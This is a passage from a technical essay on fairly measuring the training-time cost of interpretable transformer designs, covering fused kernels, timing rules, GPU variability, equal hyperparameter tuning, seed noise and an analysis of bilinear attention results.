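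A small change in the number of parameters can affect training time. The speedrun model had 64 learned scalars that controlled the strength of various connections, and changing the number to 56 or 72 saved an estimated 1.5 seconds, about 1% of the run. The cause is unknown, though memory access patterns are suspected. A safety modification that added eight scalars could therefore have appeared to make training 1% faster. Before attributing such a small difference to a modification, an experimenter should add a few unused parameters to the baseline and time it again.

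### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades because, although researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Deep networks became practical only after researchers began training them on graphics chips (GPUs). In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

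Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. She argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to test ideas outside the mainstream, so researchers may drop a good idea because it runs badly on them.

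Interpretable designs face this risk when they replace or break up the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best, as weight-sparse transformers do. In 2020, Hooker thought the next few generations of chips or specialised code would probably correct this kind of sparsity's disadvantage, but weight-sparse transformers were still inefficient to train in 2025. Chip makers have little incentive to help an unproven design. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than three years.

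She also describes software lotteries, which are easier to escape. Some interpretable designs, such as bilinear attention, consist mainly of matrix multiplications and lack only efficient code. An experimenter can write that code but can't change the chip, so a report should state whether the code or the chip is limiting the design.

The measured training time is still correct. Developers have to use the chips that exist, and running slowly on them is a real drawback whatever a design's other merits. But a researcher deciding whether the design deserves more work needs to know how much of the extra time comes from the model learning more slowly and how much from the design running slowly on current chips.

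### When the new operation has no fused kernel

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. A fused kernel does several operations in one pass, so intermediate results don't have to go to main memory and back. Standard attention benefits greatly from fusion because it computes a score for every pair of tokens in a sequence. Simple code writes all the scores to memory and reads them back for each later operation, whereas a fused kernel works on small blocks that stay on the chip.

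The speedrun code of late 2025 processed 262,144 tokens per step, or 32,768 on each GPU. With sequences of 2,048 tokens and six heads, the attention scores in one layer would fill about 0.8 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 0.24 milliseconds to read or write that much. In a 12-layer model, each extra pass over the scores would add 2.9 milliseconds, about 5% of a 60-millisecond step, and a simple implementation makes several.

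Now suppose that a new attention mechanism needs 4% more tokens to reach the loss threshold and that, without a fused kernel, each step takes 30% longer:

slowdown factor = 1.04 × 1.30 = 1.35

The price is 35%. If someone writes a kernel that cuts the step penalty to 5%, the result changes:

slowdown factor = 1.04 × 1.05 = 1.09

The price is now 9%, although the network and the number of tokens are the same.

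An experimenter without a fused kernel for the modification has several options. The figures in the table assume that the baseline's steps would take 25% longer without its fused kernel.

| Choice | Price in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the code as it stands | 35% | How much extra time would a developer need today? |
| Write the missing kernel | 9% | How much would remain after some engineering? |
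| Remove the baseline's kernel | 8% | How do the designs compare in equally simple code? |
| Assume equal step time | 4% | How much more training text does the new design need? |

Timing the code as it stands requires no assumptions, but the result includes time lost to the experimenter's inexperience with GPU programming. A large developer that wanted to use the design would write a kernel for it before a long training run, so 35% probably overstates the extra training time it would need.

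Writing the kernel gives a more useful figure, though the figure depends on how much work goes into the kernel. Engineers have spent years optimizing the baseline's kernels and are still improving them. Switching the speedrun from FlexAttention, which was already efficient, to FlashAttention 3 in September 2025 saved an estimated 3 seconds, or about 2%. A first kernel for a new operation probably has more room for improvement than that. The experimenter can estimate how much by calculating the least time the operation could take, which is either its FLOPs divided by the chip's peak speed or the bytes it must move divided by the memory bandwidth, whichever is larger. If the kernel takes three times as long as this minimum, better code might still make it much faster.

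FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, generates fused code for many variants of attention, so no one has to write a kernel for them by hand. According to METR, adopting it cut the speedrun's time by 30% in November 2024, although that record also used much longer sequences. FlexAttention lets the user change or mask attention scores, but it always applies softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, so an interpretable design that removes softmax can't use it.

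Even a small change can make an existing kernel unusable. Researchers have proposed many ways to let an attention head contribute nothing when no token is relevant, but many were incompatible with FlashAttention 3 or too slow for the speedrun. The version that competitors adopted scales each head's output after the kernel runs, using only 12 numbers from the token's representation. A researcher whose modification breaks the baseline's kernel should look for a similar reformulation before accepting the slowdown.

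Removing the baseline's kernel can understate the training time the new design adds. Both models then run on simple code, but the baseline is one that nobody would use. Both also spend so much time on memory traffic that the new design's extra arithmetic may add little to the measured time. The new operation may also have no efficient fused version, in which case the baseline's advantage is permanent and removing its kernel hides a real slowdown.

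Assuming equal step time makes the result independent of the machine. The speedrun's optimizer track makes this assumption by counting steps, which is why Prime Intellect's agents could compete on H200s, although the main speedrun requires H100s. In the example, 4% is the right figure for judging how well the new attention mechanism learns. As an estimate of training time, it is too low if the new operation will always be slower than the baseline's, and too high if a good kernel could make it faster.

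The training time measured with the existing code should be the headline figure, because it is the only one others can reproduce without writing new code. The number of extra tokens needed to reach the fixed loss should be reported beside it, to show how much of the extra time comes from slow steps.

### Kernels written by AI agents

A missing kernel used to be a good excuse for an unfavourable timing, since few interpretability researchers can program GPUs well, but it is a weaker excuse now that AI agents can help write kernels. METR found that four of the 77 speedrun records up to March 2026 were credited to an AI agent alongside a human. Two of the four were kernel improvements. Locus, an agent from Intology, fused the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster, from Aster Lab, improved how kernels access memory.

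In Brunborg's list of records, these changes saved 1.0 seconds (0.9%) and 0.4 seconds (0.5%). The gains were small, but people had been optimising this code for well over a year. An unoptimised prototype should have much more room for improvement. METR also points out that nobody disclosed how much computation the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided them. The records therefore show that agents can write kernels good enough for highly optimised code, but not how much computation or human effort a kernel takes.

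When agents write the code, the experimenter can at least give them the same budget to speed up each model. Otherwise, if agents spend a week speeding up the modified model and leave the baseline untouched, the modification could look faster than it is.

Every new kernel also needs its outputs and gradients checked against slow, simple code, because a kernel that skips part of the calculation will be fast but wrong. Another agent, Station, from Dualverse AI, found that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the size of the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months.

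### Rules for a clean clock

The speedrun's maintainers changed their timing rules after record 21, in January 2025. GPU programs start slowly because the software compiles the model and loads the kernels during the first steps. The old rules allowed for this by leaving the first ten training steps untimed, even though those steps updated the model. The new rules instead allowed an untimed warm-up on dummy data and timed every real training step, which added 0.85 seconds to the measured time, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*.

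An experimenter who copies this rule should restore the model and the optimizer to their initial state after the warm-up, so that the dummy data has no effect on training. The warm-up should also cover every configuration the run will use. If the attention window grows halfway through training but the warm-up used only the short window, the program may stop to compile during the timed run.

The first time someone ran the late-2025 speedrun code, compilation took about seven minutes, three times as long as training. Counting compilation would distort a short test. If both models train in ten minutes, but the baseline takes seven minutes to compile and the modified model takes nine, including compilation would show a 12% increase in training time. The two extra minutes would hardly matter in a run that lasts weeks.

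Leaving compilation out of the timing creates a different problem, since competitors can move work into it. One PyTorch setting searches for faster versions of the compiled kernels. It saved about 3 seconds of training time but added about 25 minutes of untimed compilation, and the maintainers banned it on the small track but still allow it on the medium track. When comparing training time with and without a safety modification, both models should use the same compiler settings, and the report should list them.

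These two rule changes raised the time for record 21 from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. In May 2025, Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, timed the record again with the latest version of PyTorch and got 3.014 minutes. The next record, which exchanged gradients between GPUs more efficiently, took 2.990 minutes. That was 0.8% faster than the re-timed baseline, but it would have looked 1.9% slower than record 21 if compared with the originally published time.

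Other PyTorch upgrades have cut the training time, one in July 2025 by 2.4% and a later one, to version 2.10, by 1.1%. An upgrade can also help the two models unequally, for example if it includes better code for an operation that only the baseline uses. So an experimenter has to time both models again after any software change and shouldn't rely on a published baseline time. *Modded-NanoGPT* recommends Docker for precise timing. Docker packages a program with fixed versions of most of the software it needs, but the GPU driver still comes from the host machine.

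A change that should affect only speed can affect the loss too. When Jordan re-timed record 21 with the new PyTorch version, he also adjusted the constants that convert the output layer to 8-bit numbers. He expected a slight improvement, but now thinks the adjustment probably explains why the next four records narrowly missed the loss target. Repeating the loss measurement after each technical change would catch such effects.

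Timing a run also requires a rule about which work counts. nanochat times only the training steps and leaves out evaluation and logging, which is sensible because people check models more often in experiments than they need to. Work that the modification itself requires should count, such as pausing every thousand steps to choose which connections to remove. A program can send work to a GPU and continue before the GPU has finished, so the timing code must wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock.

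### Variation between nodes

Even with the same software, two servers of the same type can run at different speeds. Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2026), in *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, timed matrix multiplications on the A100s of the Perlmutter supercomputer. Almost every measurement of a given GPU was within 2.5% of that GPU's best time. But the four GPUs in a single server could differ by 10%, and in the worst cases by 17%. Across the whole system the difference reached 28%, or 5–12% without the outliers, depending on the A100 model.

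A gap of this size could easily hide or reverse the effect of a modification. If a modification adds 4% to training time and the modified model runs on a node that is 5% slower, the modification appears to add 9%. If the baseline runs on the slower node instead, the modification appears to cut training time by 1%.

Training time varies even more on many nodes. Over four months, Wei and colleagues repeatedly trained a 20-billion-parameter language model on 64 Perlmutter nodes, and the slowest runs took up to 1.4 times as long as the fastest. Most of the variation came from communication. The step in which all the GPUs combine their results could take three times as long in the slowest runs as in the fastest. In one physics program, the number of slow GPUs hardly affected the running time. In another program, the variation appeared to come mainly from a few other users whose jobs sent a lot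 of data over the same network. A test on a single node avoids traffic between nodes, but the slowest GPU may matter more there because the others have to wait for it.

Rented machines can also pause for no obvious reason. *8xH100 training issue*, a post on the PyTorch forum, describes speedrun code whose steps normally took about 60 milliseconds, but one step in every few hundred took about 400 milliseconds. In a run that the poster examined, one GPU was late and the other seven waited for it. The pauses came at nearly the same steps each time on a given machine, but at different steps on other machines. One such pause every 300 steps would add about 2% to the training time.

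The simplest protection is to time both models on the same node and alternate between them. An order such as baseline, modified, modified, baseline also cancels a steady drift. If the node slows by the same amount with each run, both models have the same average delay.

The alternating runs can be short because they only need to compare step times. At 60 milliseconds a step, 300 steps take 18 seconds, so ten runs of each model take about six minutes plus the warm-ups. As with reference system time, the token counts can come from full runs on other machines.

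The median step time is less sensitive to random pauses than the mean, but it would also leave out a pause that the modification causes, such as a periodic search for connections to remove. The experimenter should look at the slowest steps of both models before discarding any. If the baseline pauses just as often on the same node, the machine is probably responsible. If only the modified model pauses, the experimenter should count that time as part of the training time the modification adds.

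## Tuning both models fairly and measuring the noise

Two runs on the same node, timed by the same clock, can still differ for reasons unrelated to the modification. Someone may have tuned one model's settings more carefully than the other's, or one run may have had a luckier random seed. Repeating the runs averages out luck but can't reveal poor tuning, because every repeat uses the same settings.

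### Two opposite errors

In the invented example below, all runs are equally long, and the losses follow the same curve as before, with a floor of 2.5 and an exponent of 0.3. The last column shows how many more tokens the modified model would need to match the baseline's loss.

| Settings | Baseline's loss | Modified model's loss | Price in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old settings for both models | 3.280 | 3.300 | 9% |
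| New settings for the modified model only | 3.280 | 3.285 | 2% |
| New settings for both models | 3.271 | 3.285 | 6% |

The first row shows the bias against a new design in code tuned for the old one. The bias affects learning rate schedules as well as architectures. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* tested other ways of lowering the learning rate at the end of a run without tuning them, and found that none helped.

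The second row describes the usual risk when people test their own method. They spend weeks tuning it and take the baseline's settings from an older paper.

### How much tuning is worth

The best evidence that both models need tuning comes from research on optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined why many new optimizers appeared to train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, yet hardly any developers had adopted them. Several papers proposing these optimizers had taken their AdamW baseline from the published GPT-3 recipe. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning only that recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A safety modification that had no effect on training speed, but was tested with a better learning rate, could therefore have appeared to cut training time by 50%.

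Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately, using models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. These speedups correspond to slowdown factors of 0.71 and 0.91. Both factors are based on token counts, so they leave out differences in time per step. Wen and colleagues report that Muon and similar optimizers take up to 10% longer per step in a good implementation, and an overhead near 10% would cancel a 1.1-fold gain.

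Giving every method the same settings does not make the comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Small errors in one setting were enough to change the ranking of the leading optimizers.

A flaw elsewhere in the code can also spoil careful tuning. The Sophia paper tuned the learning rate of its baseline, AdamW, but its code didn't fully shuffle the training text. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found that AdamW could use a much higher learning rate, and Sophia's advantage on models below 500 million parameters largely disappeared.

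Even careful studies can rank optimizers differently. Semenov and colleagues ranked two refinements of Adam above Muon, while Wen and colleagues, who ran a similar benchmark at about the same time, found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's group used batches of at least 400,000. Each ranking may be right for developers who use batches of similar size.

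AlgoPerf's first competition, which gave all entrants the same tuning budget, also found moderate gains. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* reports that the winning optimizer was about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline, averaged over eight tasks. In a separate division, where any tuning counted as training time, the winner was 8% faster than its baseline.

All of this concerns optimizers. A new architecture keeps the old update rule, so its best settings may be closer to the baseline's, but an experimenter can't know that without searching for them.

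### Giving both models the same search

Wen and colleagues describe a search that a small group can copy. They listed values to try for each setting, changed one setting at a time, and kept a new value only if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003 nats. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. For AdamW, the settings included the learning rate, weight decay, batch size, the length of the warm-up (the early steps in which the learning rate rises), the limit on gradient size, and three constants inside the optimizer.

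In one search on the 130-million-parameter model, the starting settings gave a loss of 3.298. A longer warm-up reduced it to 3.282, and halving the batch size reduced it to 3.263. On the invented curve, the full 0.035-nat reduction is equivalent to about 16% more training. The starting settings were not careless, so a researcher who tuned only one of the two models could easily create a difference in training time of that size.

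A search of this kind can miss a good combination that requires changing two settings together. It also takes many runs, since four settings with four alternative values each, searched twice, require 32 runs per model. One run of Srivastava's Adam baseline cost less than $3, and at that price the search would cost under $100 per model. On larger models, Wen and colleagues searched only the settings whose best values had differed between the small models. For AdamW, these were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size.

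The simplest definition of an equal budget is the same number of full-length runs for each model, including runs that fail. If the modification adds settings, such as the share of connections to remove, the runs used to tune them should count toward the same budget. That leaves fewer runs for tuning everything else, but a developer who adopted the modification would face the same difficulty. The experimenter should also retune the baseline, even if hundreds of people have already tuned it in a contest, because the experimenter's batch size, run length or hardware may differ from theirs.

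AlgoPerf applies this idea strictly. Each entrant submits one list of settings or ranges to be used for every task. The organisers try five combinations on each task and record the time of the fastest. They run this process five times with different random seeds and take the median. The score therefore reflects how easy an optimizer is to tune as well as how fast it is at its best.

The order of the search matters if the budget is small. When Prime Intellect's coding agents tested a new optimizer, they often tuned its special settings without first retuning the learning rate, and so abandoned promising methods. One agent also stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. Both habits would bias a comparison against an unfamiliar design.

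The agents were also slow to remove components from their recipes. Prime Intellect had them delete the components of their best recipe one at a time. In the last round, this and a new search over some settings saved about 20 of roughly 2,950 steps. Testing a baseline the same way shows whether it contains components that only slow training, which would make a modification seem to add less training time than it does.

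Default settings are easy to overlook because the experimenter didn't choose them. AlgoPerf reports that PyTorch and another software library, JAX, differ in the starting weights they give the same kind of layer, in a small constant used for normalisation, and in how they compute a popular activation function. If an experimenter leaves a new layer's starting weights at the library's default, while the baseline's layers start from carefully chosen ones, the two models are unequal before training begins.

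### Matching parameters or FLOPs

A modified model can also look good because it is bigger. Two collaborators tested a small change to the feed-forward block in the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model. The standard block multiplies a token's representation by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, squares the rest and multiplies by a second matrix. The collaborators replaced the squaring step with the product of two results, each from its own matrix. The new block would be a bilinear layer if it didn't set negatives to zero, and some researchers prefer bilinear layers because they are easier to interpret.

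The additional matrix increased the block's parameters from 4.72 to 7.08 million per layer, and its arithmetic by the same factor of 1.5. After 1,750 steps, the variant had almost the same loss as the baseline, but each of its steps took about 18% longer. A reader objected that designs with two input matrices normally use a narrower block to compensate, and that a comparison without this adjustment is very unfair.

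The collaborators then reported runs with the block narrowed from 3,072 units to 2,048, which makes the totals equal:

3 × 768 × 2,048 = 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4.72 million

At equal size, two runs of the variant finished at losses of 3.603 and 3.607, compared with 3.592 for the baseline. On the invented curve, closing that gap would take about 4% more tokens. Each step also took 105 milliseconds instead of 100, so the variant would need about 9% more training time to match the baseline. The extra parameters had hidden most of the difference in loss. The 9% figure is rough because the two models ran on different versions of PyTorch and the GPU driver, and nobody had tuned the variant's learning rate.

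In this case, matching the models' parameter counts also matched their FLOPs, because each parameter in an ordinary matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Equal parameter counts don't guarantee equal FLOPs in networks that reuse their layers, like the Universal Transformer, or that contain large lookup tables. Attention also does arithmetic that involves no parameters when it compares tokens.

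If the two models can't be matched on both parameter count and FLOPs per token, matching FLOPs per token is the better choice for measuring training time. The arithmetic ratio in the slowdown factor is then 1, and any remaining slowdown comes from data efficiency or utilisation. Matching parameters makes more sense for a developer limited by memory, for instance one whose finished model has to fit on a phone. Either way, the report should give both counts for both models.

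One can also leave the models unmatched and give each the size that reaches the loss threshold soonest. This compares training time fairly, because a larger model's extra arithmetic counts toward its time. However, the finished models will then need different amounts of compute to run, which the difference in training time doesn't measure.

### How much the loss varies between seeds

Even with fixed settings, the final loss varies between runs because random numbers determine the model's starting weights and often affect other parts of training. This noise is small in the speedrun. The Yale students ran the record code ten times and got a mean loss of 3.2794, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 nats.

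Other training code can be far noisier. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas describes a GPT-2-style model with 163 million parameters that he trained on 3.3 billion tokens. He had tested a series of changes to it, one run each, and wondered which gains were real. Rerunning the baseline with the same seed, on another machine more than a month later, produced exactly the same weights, so a repeat of that kind doesn't measure noise. Three different seeds gave losses of 3.692, 3.673 and 3.654, with a standard deviation of 0.019 nats, more than ten times the speedrun's. Changing the seed once had improved the loss by 0.018, more than limiting the size of the gradients (0.014) or switching to 32-bit arithmetic (0.013).

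Three runs give only a crude estimate of noise. The 95% confidence interval for Thomas's standard deviation is about 0.010 to 0.12. Even the lower end is seven times the speedrun's standard deviation. The two recipes have little in common, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Thomas also tried to find the source of the noise. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of about 0.015, and varying only the randomness during training gave about 0.011. He concluded that the starting weights cause most of the variation. That may be true, but with three runs in each group, a difference this large would appear about one time in three even if the two sources contributed equally.

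If he is right, starting both models from the same weights would remove part of the noise from the comparison. The experimenter can do this whenever the modification leaves most of the network's matrices unchanged, then run both models with each seed and average the differences. If a seed that is lucky for the baseline isn't lucky for the modified model, pairing the runs does little harm.

A modification can also change the amount of noise. When the Yale students lengthened the training sequences in stages, the standard deviation rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023, though they had too few runs to be sure of the cause. Estimating the noise separately for each model is safer than assuming the baseline's figure applies to both.

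### Turning noise into training time

The approximation that converts a small gap in loss into extra training time can also convert noise in the loss. At a threshold of 3.28, the slope of the invented curve is about 0.0023 nats for each 1% of extra tokens, so needing 4% more tokens corresponds to a gap of about 0.009 nats. The speedrun's noise of 0.0014 nats is equivalent to 0.6% of a run, and Thomas's 0.019 nats would be equivalent to about 8%.

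The slope is easy to measure directly. When the Yale students cut the unmodified record code from 1,440 to 1,410 steps, its mean loss rose from 3.2794 to 3.2832, or about 0.0018 nats for each 1% of the steps. This slope is slightly shallower than the invented curve's, so the same error in loss corresponds to slightly more training time for the record code.

The next table shows how many runs of each model an experimenter needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given increase in training time at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs grows with the square of the noise. Halving the increase to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs, except where that number is already close to the minimum of two.

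| Price in tokens | Gap in loss | Runs per model, noise of 0.0014 nats | Runs per model, noise of 0.019 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | 2 | 13 |
| 4% | 0.009 | 2 | 70 |
| 2% | 0.005 | 3 | about 270 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 7 | about 1,050 |

Thomas's runs cost more than $50 each, so detecting a 4% increase in training time with his code would cost about $7,000. If the noise were as low as the speedrun's, four short runs would be enough. This is a good reason to use code based on the speedrun, provided the experimenter checks that the noise is still low after adding the modification.

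Noise also distorts the search for good settings. If someone tries 20 equally good settings once each, the luckiest will appear better than average by almost two standard deviations. That is about 1% of the training time with the speedrun's noise and about 16% with Thomas's. If the other model had only five tries, it would benefit less from luck, and the comparison would be biased against it. Rerunning each model's chosen settings with new seeds, and using only the new runs to compare training times, avoids this bias. The Yale students did something similar. They tried each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them, and then gave most of the remaining ideas eight runs.

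### Reaching the target and being faster

Competitors in the speedrun must provide enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their mean loss is at most 3.28. This means that if the true mean were above 3.28, results as good as theirs would occur less than 1% of the time. Their average therefore has to be below 3.28 by a margin that shrinks as the number of runs grows. With a standard deviation of 0.0014, the margin is 0.0032 nats for four runs, 0.0012 for ten and 0.0006 for thirty. A competitor who does thirty runs can thus train for about 1% fewer steps per run than one who does four.

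The exemption for systems-only changes let records 22 to 25 through with a mean loss of probably 3.281. The excess over 3.28 was found only because the holder of record 24 did the statistics anyway. With the noise the Yale students measured, about one run in four would still have finished at or below 3.28, so a single log could have met the target. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the maintainers let all four records stand because Jordan's change to the 8-bit conversion constants was probably the cause and would be easy to undo. Record 26 was below 3.28 again.

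Even a record that passes this test may not be faster than the one before it. The rule tests whether the new code reaches the target, but measuring the effect of a modification requires comparing two models, and the same runs can give strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on the other. A 2,925-step record on the optimizer track passed the test, but the evidence that it was faster than the previous record was weak (p = 0.168). If the new code had no real advantage, a result at least that favourable would still occur about one time in six. Very small improvements are hard to confirm. On the invented curve, five steps out of 2,930 correspond to a loss difference of 0.0004 nats, and with the main track's noise, detecting that would take almost 200 runs of each version.

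The Yale students' record is a good illustration because *modded nanoGPT WR* gives all the numbers, each based on ten runs:

| Version | Steps | Mean loss | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 3.2794 | 80.40 s |
| Old record, shortened | 1,410 | 3.2832 | 78.76 s |
| New record, with XSA | 1,410 | 3.2787 | 79.85 s |

The students report p ≈ 0.0014 beside the improvement in loss over the old record, but their means and standard deviations give that value for the comparison between the new record and the target loss of 3.28. Comparing the losses of the new and old records gives a p-value of about 0.1.

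This doesn't undermine the record, because the students deliberately traded the improvement in loss for fewer training steps. The fair comparison is between the two versions trained for 1,410 steps. The difference in their losses is 0.0045 nats, about ten times its standard error, so XSA almost certainly helps the model learn.

These figures also give an estimate of how much XSA changes the training time to a fixed loss. Cutting 30 steps from the old code raised its loss by 0.0037 nats, or 0.000125 per step. At that rate, the old code would have reached a loss of exactly 3.28 after about 1,435 steps and the new code after about 1,399, or 2.5% fewer. But each step takes 1.4% longer with XSA, so training time falls by only about 1.1%.

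OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which gives competitors ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model, addresses the second question in its rules. According to its guide, record entries must show at p < 0.01 that they beat the previous best by at least 0.005 nats, which would be about 2% of a training run on the invented curve. Competitors can tune the optimizer over many runs, but they may be disqualified for searching for lucky seeds. The guide also keeps the exemption for systems-only changes.

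A researcher who hopes to show that a safety modification doesn't slow training faces the opposite temptation, since a noisy experiment will often find no significant difference. If the mean loss over three runs is exactly the same for both models, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is about −1% to 1% with the speedrun's noise. With Thomas's noise, it is about −17% to 20%, so a finding of "no significant slowdown" would be compatible with a modification that adds a fifth to the training time. Every slowdown should therefore be reported with its confidence interval, especially when it is close to zero.

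## Measured prices of interpretable architectures

Few researchers have compared an interpretable architecture with a well-tuned baseline over repeated runs. Logan Riggs came fairly close in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, which tests tensor transformers against ordinary transformers on a fork of the speedrun code. Tensor transformers use simple multiplications in place of the parts of a network that are hardest to analyse.

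### Bilinear layers and bilinear attention

In each transformer layer, a feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately. A simple block has two matrices, E and D, and between them a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. For a token with representation x, it computes:

MLP(x) = D · ReLU(E x)

This is hard to analyse because the numbers that ReLU removes depend on the input. Someone who looks only at the matrices can't tell which of their entries will matter for a given word. A bilinear layer applies two matrices to x and multiplies the results entry by entry:

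Bilinear(x) = D (L x ⊙ R x)

The symbol ⊙ means that [1, 2, 3] ⊙ [4, 5, 6] = [4, 10, 18]. Many current models use a close relative called SwiGLU, which applies a smooth nonlinear function, swish, to L x before the multiplication:

SwiGLU(x) = D (swish(L x) ⊙ R x)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed what researchers gain by leaving swish out. Any output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so a single table Q, with one weight for each pair of inputs, describes it completely. The order within a pair makes no difference, so Q can be made symmetric, and a standard result of linear algebra then splits it into separate patterns:

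output = xᵀ Q x = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, and its λ measures how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. If a few λ values are much larger than the rest, a researcher can use their patterns to work out what the layer computes, without running the model on any data. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, the two strongest patterns in favour of "5" respond to slightly different positions of the horizontal stroke at the top. In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

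Attention needs a similar replacement. Ordinary attention compares each token's query with other tokens' keys to get scores. Softmax then uses exponentials and division, so the result is no longer a sum of products. Riggs's bilinear attention computes two sets of scores from separate queries and keys, multiplies them and leaves softmax out:

scores = (q₁ k₁ᵀ) ⊙ (q₂ k₂ᵀ)

With both replacements, researchers can combine layers algebraically and look for structure across the whole network. Doubling the input to a bilinear layer quadruples every output, so the proportions between the outputs stay the same, whereas with swish they can change.

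### Four models and a threshold of 3.0

Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference, while replacing softmax attention with bilinear attention increased the number of batches by about 4%. All his experiments cost about $500 on eight H100s.

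He doesn't treat the 4% as precise. He estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

### What the 4% leaves out

The softmax models ran much faster per step because a fused kernel computed their attention. Riggs didn't want to write a kernel for bilinear attention, so he assumed that all four models took equally long per step. In the comments he describes his measure as wall-clock time, but under this assumption the ratio of times is the ratio of batch counts. The 4% therefore measures extra data, and a developer who used his code as it stood would have lost much more than 4% in time.

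Bilinear attention also gave the model about 10% more parameters, because it needs a second set of query and key matrices. One of the models he released has 18 layers and a width of 1,152. At that size, two extra matrices per layer add 48 million parameters. By the 6ND rule, 10% more parameters means about 10% more arithmetic per token:

slowdown factor in FLOPs = 1.04 × 1.10 = 1.14

The bilinear model thus needed about 14% more FLOPs, even without counting the arithmetic for the second set of scores. That is close to the pessimistic end of Riggs's range. The additional parameters probably also helped the model learn, so a bilinear model the same size as the baseline might have needed more than 4% extra data.

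Riggs tried to control for the additional parameters with differential attention, a published design that also has two sets of queries and keys but keeps softmax. Its inventors claim that it needs about 36% fewer tokens or 38% fewer parameters than ordinary attention. In Riggs's test it did 100% worse, which he says might be due to the scale, the settings or a bug in his code. The effect of the additional parameters therefore remains unknown. The result also suggests that the forked code may be poorly suited to any new attention mechanism.

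Riggs's first tests, on models about as large as GPT-2 small, also suggest that the settings favor softmax attention. The tensor variants did much worse at that size. He thinks this is because speedrun competitors had tuned the code for a softmax model of exactly that size, not because the variants improve with scale. If he is right, some of this bias probably remains at 500 million parameters, and retuning both models could reduce the extra training time. The untuned settings make bilinear attention look worse than it is, while the additional parameters and the assumption about step time make it look better. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

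A single loss threshold can't show whether the percentage of extra training time would rise in longer runs. If the four runs shared a learning-rate schedule and reached a loss of 3.0 while the rate was falling, the difference in batches would also be too small, as in the earlier example where a 9% increase looked like 2.7%.

Riggs trained each model once, so the result also depends on how much the loss varies between runs of the same code. On the invented loss curve from earlier sections, needing 4% more tokens to reach a threshold of 3.0 corresponds to a gap of 0.006 nats. If the noise were as low as in the Yale students' speedrun code, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.002 nats, and the gap would be detectable. With noise like that in Thomas's code, the standard deviation would be 0.027 nats, too large for the gap to be detected.

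The 4% also covers only the switch to an architecture that is easier to analyse. Riggs expects training such a network to be as interpretable as possible would reduce its capability somewhat further.

### The length at which bilinear attention needs less arithmetic

Bilinear attention may have an advantage on long texts. Let n be the number of tokens in a sequence and d the size of an attention head. Softmax attention needs n²d multiplications to score every pair of tokens and another n²d to combine their value vectors. It has to process every pair because each weight depends on all the scores in its row.

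Without softmax, the calculation can run in a different order. The product of two dot products equals a single dot product of longer vectors:

(q₁ · k₁)(q₂ · k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂) · (k₁ ⊗ k₂)

Here q₁ ⊗ q₂ is the list of all d² products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. Let Q̃ and K̃ be the tables of these longer queries and keys, with n rows and d² columns each, and let V be the table of value vectors. The output of attention is then Q̃K̃ᵀV. Multiplying K̃ᵀ by V first takes nd³ multiplications and gives a table with d² rows and d columns. Multiplying Q̃ by that table takes another nd³. No step goes through pairs of tokens, so the new order needs less arithmetic than softmax attention when

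2nd³ < 2n²d, that is, when n > d²

For d = 128, the crossover is at 128² = 16,384 tokens. Riggs derives the same condition and correctly compares a sequence of a million tokens with 1.6 × 10⁴, but his next sentence gives the crossover as 1,600 tokens, which is ten times too low. Someone who relied on that figure might change the order for sequences of 2,048 tokens, which would take eight times as many multiplications as softmax attention.

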